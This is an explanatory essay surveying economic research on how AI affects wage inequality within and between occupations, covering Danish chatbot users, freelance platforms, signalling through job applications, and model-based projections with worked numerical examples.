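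Exposure was not linked to pay gaps between occupations. Those gaps narrowed, with pay rising by 11.6% for assemblers but only 5% for business professionals, but the OECD attributes this largely to higher minimum wages. Pay gaps between men and women, and between younger and older workers, did not narrow more in exposed occupations either.

The link between AI exposure and narrowing pay gaps within occupations remained when Georgieff controlled for other factors, but it may not mean that AI narrowed the gaps. Few firms used AI in the years studied, and many of the exposed occupations are professional jobs in which pay usually responds slowly to output. Something else these jobs share could have narrowed their pay gaps. The OECD also points out that the gaps could have narrowed because low performers who couldn't adapt to AI left these jobs.

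In *Robots & AI exposure and wage inequality*, Jaccoud (2025) used a large European survey of earnings in 19 countries and found that occupations more exposed to AI had wider pay gaps, especially among their better-paid workers. Occupations more exposed to industrial robots had narrower gaps, particularly in the lower half of the pay distribution.

These findings may be compatible, because Georgieff measured how pay gaps changed over four years, while Jaccoud describes how wide they are in occupations with different exposure to AI. If the 90/10 ratio falls from 4 to 3.9 among managers, who are more exposed, and stays at 2 among sales assistants, managers still have the wider pay gap even though only theirs narrowed. Managers' pay probably varied a lot long before AI, so the wide gap alone is not evidence that AI caused it. Jaccoud's fixed-effects model removes some permanent differences,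 but it removes those between occupations only if it compares each occupation with itself at different dates.

The studies may also differ in how they measure exposure. Georgieff's measure misses tasks that AI affects only by enabling some other technology. It also can't distinguish abilities that AI replaces from those it makes more valuable, although the two should have opposite effects on pay gaps. But Georgieff was among the researchers from several teams who gave Jaccoud exposure data, so the measures may not be the main source of disagreement. The period could matter as much, because Georgieff's result rests on a single four-year change during the recovery from the financial crisis and might not hold for other years.

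Jaccoud argues that robots complement routine physical work, while AI makes highly skilled people more productive. The result for robots fits Danieli's account of skill replacement in routine jobs. However, many robots are in factories where unions and pay scales may have kept pay gaps narrow before the robots arrived so, as with AI, a difference in pay gaps between occupations doesn't show what the technology changed.

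Comparing countries seems to give the reverse pattern. *The Skill Premium Across Countries in the Era of Industrial Robots* (Ribeiro and Prettner, 2025) found that robots tend to increase wage inequality and AI tends to reduce it, most strongly in rich countries. The paper studied the skill premium, the extra pay of more skilled workers as a group. Robots could raise this premium by replacing less skilled workers and still narrow the pay gaps among the machine operators who keep their jobs.

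### Danish workers who use chatbots

The best evidence on pay since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard compared the earnings of workers who used chatbots with those of similar workers who didn't, before and after the release. By December 2024, the average effect on earnings, hours and hourly wages was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%.

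Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on earnings, even among people who used them daily or reported large productivity gains. An earlier version of the study, *Large language models, small labor market effects*, also found no effect among early adopters. A lack of benefit to users can't fully explain this, because in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot and trained their staff, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

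Rigid pay is not the whole explanation. Most of the workers negotiate with their employer every year, and chatbots had no clear effect on pay in any of the 11 occupations, including those where firms set pay flexibly. Changes in the work itself probably matter more. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of these tasks were new, such as checking AI output or fitting chatbots into the firm's routines. The employer gets more work done but may find it hard to tell how much of it is due to any one person's use of a chatbot.

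The results concern average pay, so they do not rule out some wage compression. If chatbots raised the pay of weaker users by 3% and lowered that of stronger users by 3%, average pay would stay about the same while a wage ratio of 1.5 fell to 1.41. But compression is hard to reconcile with the finding that pay did not change even among people who reported large gains. If chatbots help weaker workers most, many of those people should be weaker workers, and compression would have raised their pay.

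The study does rule out that large gains in output were passed on in full to users' pay. In the example of the two support agents, the assistant raised average output by 12%, so a piece rate would have raised average pay by 12% too. The study could easily have detected such a difference between users and non-users, but not a change that affected both groups equally, such as employers lowering the pay of all experienced clerks because chatbots had made experience less valuable.

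Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other employed workers. These users tended to move into occupations that pay more and where chatbots are more useful, but there were too few of them to affect the average. Chatbots may not have caused much of the increase, because people often change jobs when they find a better-paid one. If chatbots did cause much of it, they may affect pay more by helping people enter better jobs than by changing relative pay in the jobs they already have.

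### Comparisons between occupations and education groups

Few studies have examined pay gaps inside ordinary occupations since 2022, and more of the recent research compares occupations or levels of education. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) uses the hourly pay of 279,709 British employees and finds that the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations has narrowed. Between two occupations at about the 29th and 81st percentiles of exposure, the gap narrowed by roughly 2% of hourly pay. But the narrowing began in 2017, and its pace did not change noticeably when ChatGPT appeared. A study that only compared average pay before and after 2022 could easily have attributed the narrowing to AI.

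*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that the wage gain associated with exposure to generative AI shrinks as education rises. Exposure is associated with higher pay in lines of work with little competition and lower pay in the most crowded ones. The study's explanation is that AI lets more people do work that used to require a degree, which increases competition for it. This would narrow the pay gap between education groups, but gaps among people in the same job could still widen or narrow.

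### Strong and weak freelancers

Pay should change faster on freelance platforms than at ordinary employers, because clients and freelancers agree on a new price for each job. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 freelancers on the platform Upwork between January 2022 and April 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in writing, editing and proofreading won 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, compared with freelancers in less affected work. The effects on designers and artists were almost the same after the release of two image generators, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

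Hui and colleagues found that better freelancers did not lose less than others, whether they measured quality by past jobs and earnings, the skill level of those jobs, client feedback or hourly rates. They also found suggestive evidence that better freelancers lost more. In a later summary for Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the researchers said more firmly that, within an occupation, freelancers with stronger past performance had larger declines in both contracts and earnings. They suggest that weaker freelancers can now produce work close to the quality of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation.

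If so, more equal output has led to more equal earnings. But clients may also have replaced freelancers with AI. A client who replaces a $60-an-hour editor with ChatGPT saves more than one who replaces a $20-an-hour editor, just as firms in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model gain most from automating the best-paid jobs. Expensive freelancers would then lose the most work even if weaker freelancers had not improved.

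Monthly earnings depend on how much work freelancers get as well as what they charge, so they can converge without any change in the ratio of hourly pay. Hui and colleagues also could see only freelancers whose profiles were still active in April 2023. If weaker freelancers were more likely to close their accounts, the study would miss some of the largest losses among them and overstate the narrowing. Whatever its size, the narrowing was a levelling down, since average earnings in the affected occupations fell relative to other work.

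### When applications stop revealing ability

AI can also make pay more equal by making it harder for employers to tell strong workers from weak ones. Suppose two applicants would produce work worth $20 and $30 an hour, and the average applicant's work is worth $25. An employer who sees only their written applications might offer

w = m + r · (s − m)

where m is the value of the average applicant's work, s is the value that the application suggests, and r is the application's reliability, from 0 to 1. If both applications give the right impression and employers trust them completely (r = 1), the offers are $20 and $30. If r is 0.5, they are $22.50 and $27.50, and the wage ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.22. If r is zero, both applicants get $25. The gap in what they can produce is the same in all three cases.

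Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this problem on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, a substantial amount when most bids are between $30 and $250.

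Employers had good reason to value these proposals. People who wrote more tailored ones had usually spent more time on them, and those who spent more time were more likely to complete the job successfully. The theory behind this, which goes back to the economist Michael Spence, is that a signal is informative if it costs able people less than others. In Galdin and Silbert's model, a freelancer with ability a who puts effort e into a proposal bears a cost of

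C = e² / (2 · exp(a))

For a freelancer of ability a, the marginal cost of effort e is e/exp(a). If each extra unit of effort adds k to expected profit, the best choice is e = k · exp(a), so abler freelancers make more effort and tailored proposals tend to come from them. The correlation between a proposal's score and the freelancer's estimated ability was 0.55. Other things employers could see, such as country and reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

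Anyone can use a language model to tailor a proposal with almost no effort. After language models spread, employers placed much less value on tailored proposals, which no longer predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market of the earlier period without any informative proposals:

| Outcome | Change without informative proposals |
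|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | $108.02 → $102.68 (−5%) |
| Freelancers' total gains from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gains | Up by less than 1% |

If a freelancer in the top fifth used to win twice as many jobs as one in the bottom fifth, and both charged the same, changes of this size would cut the ratio of their earnings from 2 to 1.42. The most able freelancers lose partly because they tend to charge more, and employers are less willing to pay more when they can't see what the extra money buys. Freelancers who are both able and expensive lose the most, with their chances of being hired falling by 24%.

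The simulation assumes that proposals become useless and that employers find nothing to replace them, but evidence from a real tool suggests that employers do find a replacement. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed more than 5 million applications for programming and marketing jobs before and after the launch. The tool improved tailoring most for people who had previously written less tailored letters. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer then fell by 52%, even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters those were.

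Employers gave more weight to work histories instead. The correlation between a freelancer's reputation score and being contacted rose by 22%. Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in the prices freelancers asked for or the amounts they were paid, though they call this result preliminary. Their data cover only the first five months after the launch. Freelancers used the tool for only about 17% of all letters in the study, so the launch was a much weaker change than the one in the simulation.

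Outside freelance platforms, better letters may not even help weak applicants get interviews. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that language models improve weaker applicants' cover letters most, but mainly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people. Experiments on job applications and business pitches by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, 2026) show that generative AI can make screening less accurate.

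If losing signals of ability narrows pay gaps, the effect should be greatest for short jobs and new recruits, because an employer who keeps someone for a year can see how good their work is and then adjust their pay or let them go. The shift towards reputation could also open a new pay gap between people with a long record and equally able newcomers who can no longer prove themselves with a well-written application.

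## What narrower pay gaps inside jobs do to overall inequality

Most of the evidence on AI comes from comparing people who do the same work. As Lichtinger points out, experiments that hold tasks fixed reveal little about inequality between occupations. The effect on overall inequality depends on how much pay gaps narrow inside occupations and on whether the gaps between occupations narrow or widen.

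### Adding up the two parts

Suppose the variance of log wages is 0.30, of which 0.18 is within occupations and 0.12 is between them. A new technology cuts the within part by a fifth, to 0.144, but raises the between part by 0.05, to 0.17. The total rises to 0.314, so pay becomes more unequal overall even though it is more equal inside the typical occupation. Overall inequality would have fallen only if the between part had risen by less than 0.036, the amount by which the within part fell.

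Something similar seems to have happened after 1980, when automation narrowed pay gaps inside exposed demographic groups. But Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that it also explained 52% of the rise in inequality between groups. In the later phase of Danieli's model, pay gaps among routine workers also keep narrowing while routine pay falls behind all other pay.

In Freund and Mann's data on American full-time workers, differences between 93 occupations account for 30% of the variance of log wages, and differences within occupations account for the other 70%. A 10% fall in the variance within occupations would therefore lower total variance by 7%, and the variance between occupations would have to rise by 23% to cancel it. The split depends on how broad the occupational categories are. If surgeons and nurses belong to the same category, the gap between their wages counts as inequality within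 an occupation.

### A projection of much lower inequality

Althoff and Reichardt project that AI will reduce inequality within and between occupations. To estimate their model, they used an American survey that recorded people's skills when they were young, then their jobs and hourly pay from age 25 until 2022. Tests measured manual, mathematical, technical and verbal skills, and questionnaires measured social skills. Althoff and Reichardt then chose the version of the model that made the observed wages and job choices most likely.

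They also needed to know how much skill each task requires. The US government's O*NET database rates only whole occupations, so they asked language models to rate 19,530 tasks on its seven-point scale. In the estimated model, a worker whose skill falls short of the requirement loses output according to

exp(−0.044 · gap²)

where the gap is the shortfall in points. Because the gap is squared, lowering a requirement helps the least qualified most. Suppose a task requires a verbal skill of 5, and AI lowers the requirement to 4:

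| Worker's verbal skill | Output before, as a share of full output | Output after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 3 | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 84% | 25% |

More skilled workers also have a general advantage in every task, which a lower requirement leaves unchanged.

To score the effects of AI, Althoff and Reichardt asked language models three things about each task: how much time AI would save, whether AI could do at least 90% of the task alone, and how much skill a worker would need with and without AI. They repeated this for three scenarios from a forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues:

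| Scenario | What AI can do | Share of tasks AI can do alone | Change in the 90/10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 14% | −13% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days | 22% | −24% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people | 37% | −33% |

In June 2026, Althoff and Reichardt considered the slow scenario closest to what AI could already do. In the moderate scenario, average wages end up 28% higher in the long run than they would be without AI, and the 90/10 ratio in the model falls from 2.96 to about 2.25. The actual ratio among the workers surveyed was 4.01, higher than the model's 2.96 partly because the model leaves out regional, racial and gender differences in pay. The percentage changes are therefore more informative than the levels.

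The results have changed little between drafts. In November 2025, Althoff and Reichardt projected a 24% rise in average wages, with gains of over 40% for the bottom half of earners and almost none at the top. In a 2026 Stanford article, Althoff calls the research "the more optimistic case" for AI's effect on inequality.

### Why simplification matters more than automation

Almost all the narrowing in this model comes from simplification, the reduction in the skill a task requires. Simplification narrows pay gaps inside occupations, as in the table of verbal skills, and also between them, because less skilled people can compete for jobs that used to require more skill than they had, which lowers those jobs' relative pay. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

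Automation has little effect on pay gaps inside an occupation unless the automated tasks need much more or much less skill than the rest of the job. Telemarketers are an extreme case, because the language models classified all 12 of their tasks as ones AI could do. In the projections, employment in their part of the sales workforce therefore shrinks sharply, but relative pay there hardly changes.

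When AI raises productivity in one occupation more than in others, the price of that occupation's output falls, which offsets most of the gain in its relative pay. Althoff and Reichardt set the elasticity of substitution between different occupations' output at 1.57. At that value, if AI raises one occupation's productivity by 10% relative to the others and nobody changes jobs, its relative pay rises by only about 3.6%.

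Automation and augmentation matter much more for average wages. Automation alone would raise them by 8%, and augmentation alone by 22%. Simplification alone would lower them by 3% because people learn less from easier tasks, even though it makes nobody less productive at a given level of skill. Average verbal skill falls from 3.58 to 3.34 on the seven-point scale, and average technical skill from 3.40 to 3.23.

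Job advertisements offer some evidence that simplification has begun. Althoff and Reichardt measured the expertise in job adverts by their use of specialised words, as Autor and Thompson did for task descriptions. Before 2022, expertise followed the same trend in occupations with high and low predicted simplification. By early 2026, it had fallen about 0.4 standard deviations more in occupations whose predicted simplification was one standard deviation higher. This gives the model some support, but it doesn't show that less skilled people are getting these jobs, and employers may just have changed how they write adverts.

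### What happens if AI is costly to adopt

The projections so far assume that everyone uses AI, but less educated workers have been slower to adopt it, although they stand to gain most from simplification. Althoff and Reichardt therefore added an adoption cost, which covers training and reorganising the work, and estimated it from surveys of AI use in 2024. This cost is 28% of output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22% for the quarter who learn fastest.

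Suppose AI would raise a worker's output by 40% after machine costs. A slow learner keeps almost none of this gain (1.40 × 0.72 = 1.008), while a fast learner keeps about 9%. If AI would raise output by less, the firm may not adopt it for that worker.

With these costs, the 90/10 ratio in the moderate scenario falls by 15% instead of 24%, and the rise in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. Inequality still falls because simplification helps less skilled workers by more than the extra six percentage points of cost. But average pay barely grows, so the narrowing has to come largely from losses among better-paid workers.

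The forecast of a small rise in average wages is probably too pessimistic for the long run. The model applies the cost of using AI for as long as a worker uses it, but Althoff and Reichardt expect that cost to fall as the technology matures.

### Winners and losers in the same occupation

Freund and Mann leave out simplification. In their model, AI takes over part of a job, and workers spend more time on the rest. Apart from changes that affect everyone in the occupation, a worker's log pay changes by

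share of time on the automated task × (average log skill in the remaining tasks − log skill in the automated task)

Suppose clerks spend 40% of their time on records and 60% on customers. One clerk is 50% better than average with records and average with customers, while a colleague is average with records and 50% better than average with customers. If AI takes over the records, the first clerk's pay falls by 15% and the colleague's rises by 18%. The colleague's pay goes from 1.08 times the first clerk's to 1.5 times.

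In this model, people's strengths and weaknesses partly average out across the tasks in a job, and automation leaves fewer tasks to average over. If two tasks take equal time and skill varies equally in both, automating one multiplies the variance of log pay among the same workers by 2/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the two skills. With Freund and Mann's estimated correlation of 0.10 between analytical and social skills, the variance would rise by about 80%. It would fall only if the standard deviation of log skill were more than 1.6 times as large in the automated task as in the remaining one.

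That is more likely with language models than with robots. In the 2025 version of their paper, Freund and Mann found that skill varies more between workers in tasks exposed to language models than in tasks exposed to industrial robots.

The 2025 version holds the prices of occupations' output fixed. Average pay rises in the most exposed occupations, largely because the people working in them change. The largest gains go to newcomers whose weakness at processing information had kept them out. In the 2026 version, prices can change. Moderate exposure to AI then raises workers' pay on average, while high exposure lowers it because AI takes over the tasks that many highly exposed workers do best.

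Freund and Mann call the overall effect "mildly progressive", since low earners gain slightly more on average than high earners. AI lowers the return to analytical skills, which are more common among the well paid. But this doesn't settle whether total inequality falls, because people who start on the same wage can end up on very different ones. For the same group of people,

Var(new log wage) = Var(old log wage) + 2 · Cov(old log wage, change) + Var(change)

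If low earners gain more, the covariance is negative and inequality tends to fall. The last term, the variance of the wage changes, is always positive, so it pushes inequality up. In Freund and Mann's model, the standard deviation of log wages is 0.57 before AI. If the average gain declined steadily from 2% at the 10th percentile to zero at the 90th, the covariance term would lower the variance by about 0.009. If wage changes among people who started on the same wage had a standard deviation of 10%, that would add 0.010, and inequality would rise very slightly.

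The model is also better suited to studying individual winners and losers than total inequality. Differences between occupations make up only 13% of the variance of log wages in the model, compared with 30% in the data.

### Lower entry barriers against higher productivity

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) covers only the pay gaps between occupations. In its model, everyone in an occupation earns the same, and people can enter any occupation whose training requirement they meet. AI raises productivity, which tends to increase an occupation's pay, but it also lowers the training requirement, which lets in more competitors.

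Hosseini and Lichtinger used GPT-5.2 to estimate how much training each of 19,265 tasks requires with and without AI. They calculated the share of the workforce that would newly qualify for each of 923 occupations, which averaged 11 percentage points. Their conservative estimate of the working time AI could save, based on an earlier set of ratings, averaged 17%.

AI can open some occupations to many more new workers than others, even when their exposure to AI is similar. For example, AI could automate about 30% of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. Close to 30% of the workforce would newly qualify as teaching assistants, because AI takes over demanding tasks such as grading. Hardly anyone would newly qualify as an aerospace engineer, because AI mainly takes over the engineers' paperwork and few people are near the required level of training.

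The two effects of AI push inequality between occupations in opposite directions:

| Effect of AI | Variance of log pay between occupations | 90/10 ratio of occupations' pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 3.2 |
| Lower entry barriers only | 0.187 | 2.9 |
| Higher productivity only | 0.253 | 3.9 |
| Both | 0.230 | 3.5 |

Productivity gains widen pay gaps between occupations because AI saves more time in highly paid ones. Lower barriers to entry reduce pay mainly in middle and upper-middle occupations, where many people are close to qualifying. They raise pay at the bottom because some workers leave for better jobs and those who stay face less competition. At the very top, even a large cut in the training requirement lets in few people.

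With both effects, the between part rises by 0.029. The within part is about 0.20 in Freund and Mann's data, so it would have to fall by roughly 14% to keep total inequality from rising. This comparison is rough because the two studies use different wage data and define occupations differently.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also leave out the possibility that firms replace workers with machines. When they add it, the effect on inequality ranges from a strong increase to a decrease, depending on assumptions that existing data can't pin down.

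### Why the projections disagree

The three models differ in several assumptions:

| | Althoff and Reichardt | Freund and Mann | Hosseini and Lichtinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI make a task easier for the worker? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does pay differ by skill inside an occupation? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elasticity of substitution between occupations | 1.57 | 2 | 5 |
| Projected effect | Large fall in inequality | Slightly larger average gains for low earners | Wider gaps between occupations |

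The elasticity of substitution between occupations could account for much of the disagreement between Althoff and Reichardt and Hosseini and Lichtinger. In an approximation that Hosseini and Lichtinger derive, an occupation's pay changes by

[(σ − 1) · g − n] / (σ + e) per cent

Here σ is the elasticity, g is the percentage gain in productivity, n is the percentage increase in the number of workers at the old wages, and e measures how strongly higher pay attracts workers. Suppose AI makes an occupation 10% more productive and brings in 20% more workers, and e is 1. Pay then rises by 3.3% if the elasticity is 5, but falls by 5.6% if it is 1.57.

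A lower elasticity might therefore reverse Hosseini and Lichtinger's result. The estimates cited by Althoff and Reichardt and by Freund and Mann lie between about 1.3 and 2.1, so an elasticity of 5 looks high. But Hosseini and Lichtinger use much narrower occupations, which should be easier to substitute for one another.

Whether AI lowers skill requirements matters even more, and the evidence for this comes mainly from language models' judgements. Althoff and Reichardt checked some of these judgements against two human experts' ratings of economics tasks. The correlation was 0.70 for the skill needed without AI and 0.68 for the skill needed with it. But the projections depend on the difference between the two skill levels, and raters can agree on which tasks are hard while disagreeing on how much easier AI makes them.

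The ratings are also suspiciously regular. In Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario, the most common answer is that AI lowers the required skill by one point out of seven. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's ratings, more than half of the tasks at every level above the lowest drop by exactly one level out of five. This may be a reasonable guess about AI, or it may just be how language models tend to answer such questions. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that these judgements are inherently hard to validate. Althoff and Reichardt's main ratings come from Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model that was used to estimate the effects of much more capable systems.

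Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, treat the ability to change jobs as one of three basic forces that determine how technology changes pay across occupations. If people can move easily, they leave occupations where pay is falling and compete for jobs where it is rising, which keeps pay in different occupations closer together.

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, changing occupation costs the equivalent of 29% of a year's pay, whether a nurse becomes a doctor or a lawyer. Hosseini and Lichtinger built a second version in which the cost depends on both the old and the new occupation. They again used a language model to estimate how long people would need to retrain. In this version, AI shortens the average retraining time from 1.15 to 0.89 years, which eventually reduces inequality between occupations by about 9%. But about 80% of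 that reduction takes nine years, and the 9% estimate leaves out the productivity gains that widened the gaps in the first version.

### Job loss and income from capital

None of these projections covers job loss. Althoff and Reichardt assume that everyone who leaves one occupation finds work in another, so total employment stays the same in their model. Wage statistics also leave out people without jobs. When the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs, as in the earlier example of the accounting clerks, measured pay gaps can narrow even though incomes have become more unequal.

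People who never find a first job are also missing from wage statistics. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found that American vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones after the release of ChatGPT. In Sweden, according to the researchers writing in ProMarket, employers highly exposed to AI have mainly cut back on hiring 22- to 25-year-olds, and the change in how many people of that age left or lost their jobs was about a quarter as large.

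The projections also leave out income from capital, such as profits, dividends and rents on machines. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, if machines do 22% of an occupation's work, about 20% of its revenue pays for them. The wage figures don't show who receives this money.

Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and capital the other 40%. The best-off tenth of people receive 25% of all wages and 70% of all capital income, which gives them 43% of total income. AI then narrows pay gaps, which reduces this group's share of wages to 22%, but it also raises capital's share of total income to 50%. If the group still receives 70% of capital income, its share of total income rises to 46%, so income inequality grows even though wages have become more equal.

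Althoff and Reichardt warn that owners of capital could gain disproportionately if returns on capital rise faster than wages. They add that AI is cheap to start using, so it could reduce inequality by helping small businesses compete, but the high fixed cost of producing AI could concentrate income in a few large firms.
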